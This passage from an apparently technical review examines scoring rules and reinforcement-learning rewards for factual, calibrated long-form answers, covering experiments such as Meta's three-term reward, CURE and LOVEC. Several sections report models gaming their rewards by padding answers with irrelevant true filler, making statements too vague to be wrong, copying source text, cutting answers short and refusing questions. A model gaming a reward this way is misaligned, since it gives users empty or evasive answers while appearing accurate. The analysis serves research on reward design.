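z + 1 − (z − p)² − e,

where e is the fixed cost per claim, so an honest claim earns 1 + q² − e on average. With e at 0.6, this is the reward noted earlier that pays 0.4 for a claim the model knows to be false. The ten-claim list earns 8.8 in total. Ten known falsehoods at zero confidence would add 4.0, and ten filler claims at 0.99 would add 13.8.

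These totals are calculated from the published formula, and Liu and Wang do not report that their model padded its answers. They describe severe overconfidence, with about 95% of confidence scores above 0.9, and give no claim counts for these runs. A model that overconfident could hardly have earned the 0.4, since a false claim marked 0.95 loses 0.5. Their training also penalised answers that failed a relevance check, which limits filler.

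The problem comes from the 1 added to each claim's score. It only shifts the total by a constant when the number of claims is fixed, but it rewards every additional claim when the model decides how many to make. Without the added 1, an honest claim scores q² − e, so the threshold is √e, or about 0.77 when the penalty e is 0.6. A designer who wanted a threshold of 0.6 would set e to 0.36.

### Giving every model the same claims

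The simplest remedy is for the evaluator to choose the claims, by preparing a list of true and false statements about a subject and asking every model for its confidence in each. Without false statements, a model could get a perfect score by marking every statement as certainly true.

Sempere and Lawsen suggest two ways to score forecasters on the same set of questions. A website can require a forecast on every question, or it can fill in blanks with the community's median forecast and average over all the questions. The second version suits long answers better because the model can still write freely. If the model does not mention a claim on the list, the evaluator scores that claim at a default confidence d. Leaving the claim out then worsens the model's score by (q − d)² on average, compared with stating its honest confidence q. Including hard claims no longer hurts the score, and adding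 filler that isn't on the list doesn't improve it.

Even with a fixed list of questions, the results depend on how the questions were selected. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests models on forecasts about simulated worlds, including the strategy game FreeCiv, and draws equal numbers of questions from each band of probability. Its excess Brier score leaves out the uncertainty that no forecaster could remove. On 750 mid-range FreeCiv questions, the 24 models average 0.141, which is worse than the 0.075 scored by a forecaster who always answers 0.5. Weighting the questions to undo the selection raises the models' average only to 0.143, but raises the constant forecaster's score to 0.096. The comparison between models is fair because they all face the same questions, but how far they fall behind the constant forecaster depends partly on how those questions were selected.

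A more serious problem with long answers is that a list of claims written in advance will miss most of what a model invents, so a made-up prize or book goes unscored. The evaluator still has to extract and check the claims in the answer itself, so the model is again choosing which claims get scored.

### Weighting claims by relevance

Philosophers who study the accuracy of beliefs face the same choice between sums and averages. They usually compare two sets of beliefs about the same propositions. *Epistemic Expansions* (Carr, 2015) argues that sets covering different propositions should sometimes be comparable too, and shows that simple ways of extending the usual measures lead to a version of Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion". In Parfit's original, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living counts as better than a smaller, flourishing one.

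Talbot's *Repugnant Accuracy* considers several ways to value a set of beliefs by its accuracy. If we add up the accuracy of each belief, a vast collection of faint hunches about whether particular points in space contain a particle is worth more than all human wisdom. If we average accuracy, or count only inaccuracy, knowing everything is no better than being certain of a single truth. Talbot concludes that accurate beliefs on boring topics, such as the number of dust motes on a desk, must have either no value or infinitesimal value, so that no number of them could outweigh one interesting belief.

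Filler claims must get a weight of exactly zero, because any weight above zero lets a model lower its score by adding enough filler. Suppose an evaluator weights each claim's Brier score by relevance and divides by the total weight. With a weight of zero, ten filler claims leave the score of the ten-claim list at 0.142. If a lenient judge gives them a weight of 0.2 each, the score falls to 0.120, and with enough filler it approaches 0.01. Even a perfect relevance judge would not stop the model from dropping hard but relevant claims, because Theorem 1 still applies to the claims that remain.

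*Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each claim's correctness by its relevance to the question, averages the results over the answer, and does the same with the confidences. It groups answers by confidence and measures the gap between the two averages, as in ordinary expected calibration error. A true but irrelevant claim counts as wrong. The seven-claim answer has a gap of 0.08, and adding ten irrelevant claims marked 0.99 widens it to 0.61.

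This strongly discourages filler, but it changes what confidence means. The model's best stated confidence is now the probability that the claim is true multiplied by its relevance, so a reader who sees 0.1 can't tell whether the claim is doubtful or irrelevant. A model that adapted to the measure could also give its filler zero confidence, which would shrink the gap to 0.03. Averaging within each answer also hides errors, because a false claim marked 1 and a true, relevant claim marked 0 cancel out.

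In Yuan and colleagues' tests on LongFact, where the models stated their confidence in words, Llama-2-7b had an error of 0.21 on this measure and 0.14 when each answer received a single confidence value. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.09 either way. Yuan and colleagues interpret the wider gap between models as a sign that the measure is stricter. But the measure changes both the unit of scoring and the role of relevance, so these results do not show how much relevance contributed.

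### Scoring against what the reader expected

A claim can also be scored by how much it improves on what the reader already believed. Let b be the probability the reader gave the claim before reading the answer. The model's score is the reader's squared error minus its own, (b − z)² − (p − z)². The variance terms cancel on average, so an honest claim (p = q) has an expected score of (q − b)². Honest reporting still maximizes the model's expected score as long as the model cannot influence b.

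The scores depend on how the baseline b is chosen. The table compares setting b to 0.5 for every claim with setting it to a reader's expectations, which are made up but plausible.

| Claim | Probability of being true | Reader's expectation | Average payment if b is 0.5 | Average payment if b is the reader's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler that the reader already knows | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
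| A falsehood that nobody would believe | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| A well-supported fact, new to the reader | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| A guess | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| A popular myth, marked as unlikely | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

With a baseline of 0.5, filler and absurd falsehoods score higher than the new fact, so the baseline fails at its one purpose. When the baseline is the reader's own expectation, filler and absurd falsehoods score almost nothing, and correcting a myth scores highest.

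Metaculus, another forecasting website, deliberately uses a simple baseline. Its Baseline score compares a prediction with a fixed "chance" baseline, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calls "pretty easy to beat", and many scores are positive even on difficult questions. One leaderboard adds up these scores, which rewards people for predicting on many questions. That is reasonable for a website that wants more forecasts and posts the questions itself, but a model that writes its own questions would be rewarded in the same way for padding its answer with more of them.

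When forecasters are scored against each other, averaging the scores can still discourage them from answering. Sempere and Lawsen consider a forecaster who knows that an event will not happen when the crowd gives it a 5% chance. By their calculation, being right beats the crowd by only 0.00125. Good forecasters beat it by 0.05 or more on average, so answering would lower a good forecaster's average. Summing the scores removes that problem but encourages copying. If the baseline is the average of other people's scores, submitting the crowd's mean forecast never does worse than the baseline and does better whenever people disagree. With two forecasters at 0.2 and 0.8, the copied forecast of 0.5 gains 0.09. The baseline for a claim should therefore be a single expectation, not an average of several readers' scores.

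Subtracting the baseline's score, rather than dividing by it, also matters. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that the widely used skill score, the percentage improvement over a baseline's Brier score, is not proper. If an evaluator calculated this percentage for each claim and the baseline was 90%, a model that believed a claim was 70% likely would get its best expected score by stating 99.5%.

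Even with a good estimate of b, the reader's expectation, the total score never falls when the model adds an honest claim. If the evaluator subtracts e for each claim, adding one raises the total only when the model's probability for it differs from b by more than the square root of e, or by more than 0.2 if e is 0.04. If the evaluator also updates b after each claim, repeating a claim earns no credit, because a reader who has just accepted a statement learns nothing from hearing it again.

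A surprising claim can still be irrelevant. For example, a reader would give almost no chance to any particular phone number for a stranger's grandparents in 1972, so stating the correct one would earn nearly the full point. The baseline only screens out what the reader already knows, so the evaluator must also judge relevance. Rewarding a guess makes sense only if the reader sees the confidence attached to it. If the final text omits that number, the reader gets a bare assertion that is more likely false than true, and the model still earns the 0.02 for a confidence the reader never saw.

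## Training experiments that reward supported claims

The thresholds worked out earlier apply to a model that can accurately estimate how likely each of its claims is to be true and chooses claims to maximise its score. Real models learn by trial and error instead. In a typical experiment, a model writes several answers to the same question, a checker labels the separate claims in each one, and those labels determine the answer's claim-level reward. Training then makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Some models trained this way filled their answers with true but irrelevant statements, while others cut their answers down to a few safe sentences.

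### Meta's experiment with three reward terms

Chen and colleagues, at Meta, ran the most detailed comparison of rewards. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and had a larger model write 7,000 fact-seeking questions, such as why some materials conduct electricity better than others. The small model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, reasoning before each answer, and they fine-tuned it on the answer to each question with the highest precision. They used the other 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning. The model wrote four answers to each, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average.

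Their reward is the sum introduced earlier of precision, a detail term with weight λ, and a judge's preference (which they call relevance) with weight μ. The judge is the original Llama model, which writes its own answer to the question and compares the new answer with it.

An answer from an early run shows why relevance matters. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model said that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and a high detail level, though it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

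Chen and colleagues tested five versions of the reward on six sets of questions: LongFact, biographies, and four collections that include real users' requests and questions chosen for their difficulty. The table gives averages over the six sets. The win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so 50% means no overall preference.

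| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small detail weight | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
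| All three, large detail weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Every version raised precision by at least 22 points, and some of that gain was useful. When asked about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, the original model gave a false founder and a made-up yearly number of emergency visits. The model trained for precision and relevance left out both and added the hospital's address.

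But GPT-4o rated the answers from the precision-only run below the original ones. Adding a small detail term to the reward raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate still fell to 36.9%, the lowest in the table. Chen and colleagues found more general statements in the answers that were true but less relevant to the question. The counts fit that description. Compared with precision alone, each answer had on average 8.3 more supported claims and only 0.4 more unsupported ones, so about 95% of the net increase was supported. An 8-billion-parameter model that started at 45% precision is unlikely to have found that many specific facts it could state safely, and could more easily have added general filler.

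Filler explains only part of the gain in precision, though. Rewarding precision and relevance together raised precision 23 points above the original model's and brought the win rate above 50%. The gain in precision was 25 points when the reward was precision alone and 30 points when it combined precision and detail.

### What a heavier detail weight added

With relevance in the reward, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 increased supported claims from 29.0 to 44.2 per answer and unsupported claims from 10.8 to 17.0. The win rate fell from 54.4% to 45.7%. Some increase in doubtful claims was expected because, as calculated earlier, a larger λ lowers the threshold for including a claim.

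However, the model stayed nearly as accurate while writing 50% more claims. About 71% of the net increase in claims was supported, compared with 73% of all claims at a λ of 0. The average answer contained six more unsupported claims. These averages don't show whether the new claims were ordinary ones or a mixture of filler and guesses. An equal mix of filler claims, 99% of them supported, and guesses, 43% of them supported, would also average 71%.

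The result at the smaller weight, a λ of 0.01, is harder to interpret. Going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 points through the detail term, while the accompanying rise in precision adds almost 0.05. The answers from the precision-and-detail run would therefore have scored higher under precision alone as well. The precision-only run had not yet found all the filler that would have raised its reward, and chance may explain some of the difference between the two runs. Chen and colleagues give only one result for each reward, so the size of the chance variation is unknown. The incentive is clearer at a λ of 0.1, where the extra detail adds about 0.04 points, roughly twice what the model loses in precision and relevance if the training judge agreed with GPT-4o.

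### How far the results carry over

Because the runs share a starting model, a set of questions and a training method, differences between them must come from the reward or from chance. This is good evidence of cause and effect for this model, but weaker evidence of how readers would judge the answers, since Chen and colleagues did no human evaluation, citing its cost. They used different models as judges in training and testing, and switched from a faster version of VeriScore to the original for the final scores. But both versions count a true but irrelevant claim as supported, so the switch doesn't stop filler from counting in the final scores.

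The same weakness appeared when Chen and colleagues tried another training method, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. They preferred the answer with higher precision and kept the two answers' lengths within about 10% of each other. Average precision reached 67.8%, almost the same as in the run with precision and relevance, but the win rate was only 37.8%.

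A separate group found a similar drop in a different model. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with VeriScore as the reward. The share of false claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but its score also fell from 54.7 to 42.2 on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares answers to general requests. They give examples of the model raising its reward by adding irrelevant facts and by replacing details with statements too general to be wrong, but they do not count how often it did either. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the AlpacaEval score fell by only 3.3 points.

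The gains in factuality also depend on the starting model. *Only Say What You Know* repeated the training with the VeriScore reward and measured F1@K, averaged over five sets of questions. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 61.5 to 68.0, while Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each lost about half a point and Qwen3-14B gained 1.7. Chen and colleagues used the Llama model. Amatya and colleagues ran a reproduction with about a tenth of the training steps and found much smaller gains in precision and a lower level of detail.

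### Answers that shrink

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone leads to short answers, but in their own precision-only run, supported claims rose by 6.5 per answer. The model could raise precision by adding filler instead of writing less.

The earlier supervised stage did shorten the answers. Fine-tuning on the most precise of ten answers raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5, and that number fell on all six sets of questions. Chen and colleagues note that more factual answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements. A model trained to imitate them may learn to write shorter answers as well as more accurate ones.

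*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* reports much larger reductions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, a reasoning model from Xiaomi. The reward was 1 if every claim in the answer was supported and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 points for answers with little information. The table compares the models before and after training, for the version in which the checker also saw a summary of the model's reasoning. FACTS Grounding is a test in which the model answers from a supplied document. Correct claims per answer is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct.

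| Model | Test | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims per answer | Answers with no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 85% → 91% | 19.7 → 14.5 | 32% → 52% |
| MiMo-7B | Biographies | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19% → 27% | 3.8 → 3.1 | 1% → 10% |
| MiMo-7B | FACTS Grounding | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85% → 94% | 12.1 → 5.1 | 35% → 79% |
| Qwen3-4B | LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 90% → 97% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 38% → 73% |
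| Qwen3-4B | Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 29% → 76% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 5% → 44% |
| Qwen3-4B | FACTS Grounding | 8.5 → 4.2 | 84% → 93% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 47% → 79% |

When the checker saw only the final answer, Qwen3-4B's LongFact answers fell further, to 11.2 claims.

How much correct information a shorter answer loses depends on how accurate the model was before training. On LongFact, where nine in ten of its claims were already correct, Qwen3-4B dropped about three correct claims for every error it removed. On biographies, where most of its claims had been false, it made about ten fewer errors per answer and gained a correct claim. The 44% of biographies with no error overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers count a refusal as error-free. When they read the outputs, they found that the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the biography questions, which would account for most of the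 44%.

Chen, Asai and colleagues used a similar all-or-nothing reward on Qwen3-8B, but an answer lost the reward only if the retrieved documents contradicted it. Claims that the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted were not penalized. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The AlpacaEval score stayed almost the same, at 53.9. The training worked only with a strong enough penalty for diverging from the original model. With a weaker penalty, the model got the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers.

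Models that answer from supplied passages can also avoid unsupported claims by copying the text. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that the passages supported. Its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of copied text rose from 39% to 73%. The reward approached its maximum even though the answers contained fewer of the expected facts.

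The researchers then penalised copying directly. The share of copied text fell to 12%, but the model declined to answer 65% of the questions. Two thirds of its sentences contained so little information that the checker accepted them based on the question alone, up from about a fifth before training. For example, the model replied to a question about a song with "The song was released". A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept copying at its old level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers were still shorter than before.

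### Paying for length

*Enhancing Reliability* penalized sparse answers by up to 0.2 points, but this was too weak to keep answers from getting shorter, since an answer lost a full point for one false claim. The researchers therefore tried two other rewards for detail.

The first gave a point when a judge model, instructed to ignore accuracy, rated the new answer as more informative than the model's answer from before training. It did not raise the number of claims much. The researchers suspect that the judge still rated the shorter answers higher because the original ones contained so many errors.

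The second, the unchecked claim count mentioned earlier, divided the number of claims in the new answer by the number in the original answer, up to a maximum of 1. It made answers longer late in training but reduced their accuracy. A model whose answer had fewer claims than the original could recover points by adding any claim, true or false. The researchers publish the comparison as training curves without exact figures.

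*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* reports a better result. Baidu researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model once with FActScore alone as the reward and once with an added term for the number of claims. On LongFact, the added term raised recall at 64 from 0.41 to 0.65 and lowered precision only from 0.78 to 0.76. Precision fell more on questions based on Wikipedia articles, from 0.65 to 0.57, while recall at 32 rose from 0.47 to 0.62.

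The win rate on LongFact rose from 30% to 70%, whereas in the Meta experiment a larger detail weight lowered the win rate. The two figures measure different things. The Baidu researchers told their judge to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, which favours a longer list of true statements. Chen and colleagues used a general prompt about how well the answer followed the user's instructions. Whether extra detail counts as an improvement or as padding therefore depends partly on the judge's instructions. Neither group asked human readers to judge the answers.

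### Paying for particular content

A reward can also specify what a good answer should contain. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Enhancing Reliability*, had two language models write a checklist of required and optional points for each question. They then trained two small models with several rewards, keeping everything else the same. One reward gave credit only to answers with no unsupported sentence. Another added terms for detail and relevance like those in the Meta experiment, each weighted 0.1.

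| Reward | Qwen3-4B: claims | Qwen3-4B: checklist coverage | Qwen3-4B: fully supported answers | 8B model: claims | 8B model: checklist coverage | 8B model: fully supported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.0 | 0.46 | 21% | 19.4 | 0.36 | 21% |
| Support only | 11.7 | 0.33 | 41% | 8.6 | 0.16 | 51% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 19.9 | 0.42 | 31% | 8.9 | 0.22 | 50% |
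| Checklist only | 36.0 | 0.55 | 10% | 34.5 | 0.53 | 15% |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 24.9 | 0.50 | 27% | 17.8 | 0.46 | 38% |

The detail and relevance terms brought Qwen3-4B's answers to 19.9 claims, more than the original model's answers had, but the new answers covered less of the checklist. This is more direct evidence of padding than a lower win rate, because the checklist sets out what the answers should have contained. The same two terms hardly lengthened the answers of the 8B model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek's outputs, so a reward that restores detail in one model can fail to do so in another.

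Rewarding the checklist alone led Qwen3-4B to more than double its claims, and the share of fully supported answers fell from 21% to 10%. The increase in claims accounts for part of that fall, and Wang and colleagues report that the share of individual claims with support changed much less. Rewarding support, checklist and relevance together gave both models better coverage and a larger share of fully supported answers than they had before training. The checklists also come from language models, so a fact that both checklist writers missed or got wrong would distort both the training and the test.

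Pham and colleagues instead changed which sentences can earn a reward. A sentence gets credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, the passages support it, and the checker would not have accepted it given only the question. Training compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so an empty sentence gains nothing from being in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the error rate in sentences the models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported sentences they wrote rose by a median of 46%. Human annotators confirmed the fall in errors. Two judge models rated the answers about as good as the original models' answers, while the other rewards in the comparison made answers worse.

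The test for empty sentences catches only filler that follows from the question. "Leon Wildes is a person" would fail it, but a correct statement about immigration law would pass. In this setup, the supplied passages would still have to support that statement. If a model answered from memory and a web search checked its claims, the support wouldn't have to come from a fixed set of passages.

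## Training models to label or leave out uncertain claims

In the experiments described so far, a checker scored each claim after the model had written it, and the score didn't depend on how confident the model was. A model can also show its confidence beside a doubtful claim, or leave the claim out. To do either, it must first tell its doubtful claims from its sound ones, and several groups have trained models to do that.

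### Listing claims before writing the answer

In Liu and Wang's method, CURE, the model reasons about the question and gives a confidence, with a short justification, for each claim it considers. It then writes the list of claims and confidences described earlier. A filter removes claims with confidence below a cut-off, and a further prompt turns the rest into prose that shows each claim's confidence.

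The instructions for the training examples require every candidate claim, however doubtful. One example is about the Haymarket Riot, a labour protest in Chicago in 1886. Police had fired on strikers the day before. The claim that they killed two demonstrators is scored 0.4, the claim that they killed several is scored 0.95, and the finished answer uses only the second.

Training starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, uses the questions from the Meta experiment, and has three stages.

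In the first stage, the model learns the format from 2,987 example answers. A larger Llama model has corrected the confidences in these answers using VeriScore's verdicts, giving supported claims a confidence above 0.8, inconclusive ones about 0.5 and unsupported ones near 0. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning.

The second stage trains the confidences. The model writes four answers to each question, and the larger model corrects the confidences in the answer with the worst Brier score without changing its claims. Direct preference optimisation then makes the corrected version more likely. Both versions contain the same claims, so the training doesn't reward the model for choosing easier ones.

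The third stage uses the claim-level reward described earlier, with its penalty of 0.6 per claim. An answer that breaks the format or relevance rules gets a reward of −1. The training update skips the words and numbers that express confidence, so this reward cannot directly raise the model's stated confidence.

The penalty of 0.6 applies only in training. When the model answers a user, the cut-off is 0.8. A well-calibrated model with the ten-claim list would write six claims and show the reader four. Claims 5 and 6, at 0.75 and 0.65, earn reward in training but fall below the cut-off. A developer can change the cut-off at any time, but must retrain the model to change the penalty.

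### What the stages changed

FactBench consists of questions on which chatbots often make errors. The first row of the table shows results for the model from the Meta experiment, whose answers don't include confidence levels.

| Model | FactBench: accuracy | FactBench: AUROC | LongFact: accuracy | LongFact: AUROC | Biography: accuracy | Biography: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's trained model | 77.1% | – | 79.4% | – | 47.1% | – |
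| CURE after stage 1 | 78.1% | 0.605 | 83.7% | 0.598 | 49.2% | 0.618 |
| CURE after stage 2 | 82.5% | 0.648 | 89.8% | 0.656 | 64.7% | 0.688 |
| CURE after stage 3 | 84.4% | 0.667 | 90.2% | 0.669 | 65.9% | 0.676 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in stage 2, which only corrected confidences. Liu and Wang suggest that better calibration also helps the model write true claims. A simpler explanation is that the cut-off of 0.8 could catch more false claims once the confidences were corrected. Before stage 2, the model was badly overconfident on biographies, with an expected calibration error of 0.438, so many false claims would have passed the cut-off. Afterwards, the error was 0.195.

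The comparison with Meta's model is less controlled than the comparison between stages, because VeriScore extracted claims from the Meta model's prose but checked the list of claims that the CURE model had written. Some of the difference may come from how the two lists divide the same information into claims.

An AUROC of 0.667 is still closer to chance than to perfect ranking. On biographies, confidences computed from the original model's word probabilities did slightly better than the trained ones, at 0.691. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's good calibration scores on this test to low accuracy combined with uniformly low confidence. That could explain a good Brier score or calibration error, but not the AUROC of 0.691, since uniform confidence would give about 0.5.

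A second model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 53.2% to 80.4% accuracy on FactBench, but only 24.6% of its claims on Biography were supported. Its expected calibration error on Biography was 0.256. If both Biography figures covered only claims marked with a confidence of 0.8 or higher, the calibration error would have to be at least 0.55. At least one of the figures must therefore include claims that the cut-off hides, so it is unclear how often a reader of the final biography would see a false statement.

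To see how much the filter reduces coverage, Liu and Wang plotted accuracy against recall for six training penalties, from 0 to 1.0, and five cut-offs, from 0 to 0.8. They measured recall on FactRBench, which supplies a reference list of claims for each question. A penalty of 0.6 gave the best curve. At 1.0 the model became too cautious and recall fell. Raising the cut-off increased accuracy but lowered recall. The curves for all workable settings lay above both the original model and Meta's. However, the accuracy in these plots is an average over the other three tests, so the two axes describe different answers. The plots also omit claim counts, so they can't confirm the prediction that a lower penalty makes a model list more doubtful claims.

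### Why one reward for truth and calibration failed

Liu and Wang tried a simpler design that trains truth and calibration together, using the joint reward worked through earlier. With sixteen answers compared per question, accuracy on FactBench reached 83.9%, close to CURE's 84.4%, but AUROC reached only 0.620. About 95% of the confidences were above 0.9, so a cut-off of 0.8 would have removed almost nothing.

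They explain that as training raised the share of true claims, the penalty for marking every claim with high confidence nearly disappeared. If 84% of claims are true, marking each one 0.95 instead of 0.84 lowers the score by about 0.01 points per claim on average, while replacing a false claim with a true one raises it by about 1.9. Giving more weight to the rarer false claims hardly helped, raising AUROC only from 0.620 to 0.621.

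The other reason is that this kind of reinforcement learning compares whole answers, and each answer contains different claims. An answer with more true claims usually scores higher even if its confidences are worse. In the joint runs, the calibration part of the reward rose and fell with the truth part. Rewarding calibration alone in the same way left AUROC at 0.602, no better than the earlier 0.605. Training on the preference pairs with identical claims raised it to 0.648.

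The Brier score and expected calibration error rank these runs differently. On FactBench, Stage 2 of CURE left calibration error almost unchanged (0.157 before, 0.159 after) and worsened the Brier score from 0.200 to 0.214. One of the joint runs had a Brier score of 0.181, better than the finished model's 0.195. The case against joint training therefore depends on AUROC and on the bunching of confidences near 1.

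Liu and Wang distrust the other two scores because a model can do well on them by giving every claim the same confidence. Their own results show this. If 84% of the scored claims are true, marking every one 0.84 gives a Brier score of 0.13, which is better than any model they trained. This also means that the confidence numbers CURE shows to readers are poor as probabilities, even if they rank the claims usefully.

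The ranking of claims by confidence matters most for a filter. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* rescaled Llama-3.1-8B's confidences on trivia questions and cut its calibration error from 0.046 to 0.013. Its score for selective answering, which measures how errors build up as the model answers more questions, stayed at 0.523. Rescaling can change how many claims pass a cut-off of 0.8, but it can't move a true claim above a false one that ranked higher.

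Confidence scores can also bunch too close to the top in models that have had no special training. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) found that Qwen3-8B gave so many trivia answers nearly full confidence that any cut-off that kept an acceptable share of the true answers also kept about 24% of the false ones. They suspect that when a model has little information about a claim, being asked about it makes the model more likely to accept it. For example, it might give 60% confidence both to the claim that Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990.

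Their remedy is to have the model produce rival claims, rate its confidence in each one separately, and divide the original confidence by the total whenever the total exceeds 1. In the birth-year case, 0.6 becomes 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. On 1,000 trivia questions, total confidence across rival answers tended to be higher when the model's own answer was wrong, as the explanation predicts. They then average the corrected confidence with a measure of how often the model repeats the claim when it answers again.

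Neither rescaling nor rivals will catch an error that the model makes consistently. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration* also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. With the paper's method, GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.412 on these questions, compared with 0.006 on ordinary trivia. GPT-4o stated the misconceptions as fluent, confident claims, so a cut-off would not remove them. The paper recommends an outside source of evidence, or cross-examination, for such questions.

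### Scoring sentences without removing them

The type of reinforcement learning that failed for Liu and Wang worked in another experiment. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (*LOVEC*, 2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. The method leaves false sentences in place but is meant to give them low scores.

The reward is a logarithmic score, averaged over the sentences, plus a small bonus for truth. In the published code, a sentence whose score matches its accuracy perfectly can earn up to 31.6 points, while the truth bonus is at most 1.5. Liu and Wang's joint reward gave truth and calibration equal weight. This difference may explain why the first model learned to grade its statements while Liu and Wang's mostly learned to make more true ones, though the two experiments also differ in their models, their training questions and the size of the unit scored.

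Averaging means that extra sentences don't raise the score by themselves, but it could still favour easy ones. Zhang and colleagues rule this out as the source of their gains with a test in which every model scores the same prewritten answer. This gives calibration scores the fixed list of claims they need for a fair comparison. The table gives the results, using a version of calibration error that allows for partly true sentences. The biographies were not part of the training.

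| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Training topics: Brier score | Training topics: calibration error | Biographies: Brier score | Biographies: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.166 | 0.258 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.085 | 0.042 |
| Preference pairs | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.073 |

The preference pairs resemble CURE's in that the two versions in each pair contain the same sentences and differ only in their scores. Here, training on them worked about as well as reinforcement learning.

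Training barely changed the text that the models wrote themselves. The original model averaged 134 words per answer and a factuality of 0.72, and the one trained by reinforcement learning averaged 131 words and 0.73. Zhang and colleagues also read 100 outputs from each trained model and found no repetition loops or stock templates. So a model can learn to express doubt without padding its answers or cutting them short. However, the answers still contain errors that readers have to use the scores to find, and readers can't tell from a middling score which half of a sentence is wrong.

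### Reliability labels inside the reasoning

A model can also use uncertainty labels only to decide what to write, without showing them to the reader. *Only Say What You Know* trains models to label each step of their reasoning "reliable" or "unreliable" and to build the answer from the reliable steps. For the training examples, VeriScore measured the share of supported claims in each step, and steps above a cut-off were labeled reliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the original answer, removing or softening claims that depended on unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000, the rewriting raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%.

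Averaged over five tests, Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 60% to 71% after training, while its recall at K fell from 79% to 73%. Llama-3.1-8B improved on both measures, with precision rising from 63% to 70% and recall from 68% to 79%. Leaving out doubtful claims worked far better than refusing whole questions. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to refuse when unsure had an F1@K of 30, compared with 69 for the version that left out doubtful claims.

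After training, the Qwen models wrote answers that were 56% to 63% shorter, while their reasoning shrank by only 3% to 13%. Recall fell much less than answer length. Some of the missing text was false, but supported claims may also have been lost without lowering recall, because recall is capped at K. A model that used to make twice as many supported claims as the target K could drop half of them and keep the same recall score.

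To test whether the labels control the answer, the researchers flipped each label with some probability before the model wrote its answer. Relabeling more of the unreliable steps as reliable made answers longer, and relabeling more of the reliable steps as unreliable made them shorter. This is causal evidence that the model uses the labels to decide how much to write. But the researchers reported only the effect on length, so the test doesn't show how much accuracy depends on the labels being right.

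A separate comparison suggests that the labels in the reasoning account for some of the improvement, but not all of it. On biographies, training raised Qwen3-14B's F1@K from 43.5 to 54.7. Training on the trimmed answers without any labels in the reasoning raised it to 48.1, which is about two fifths of the full gain.

*Only Say What You Know* recommends a cut-off of 0.4 for counting a step as reliable. Of five values tested between 0.2 and 0.6, those around 0.4 to 0.5 scored best. The cut-off is low enough that a step can count as reliable when more than half of its claims are unsupported, and GPT-5 was instructed to treat reliable steps as fully correct and not to hedge them.

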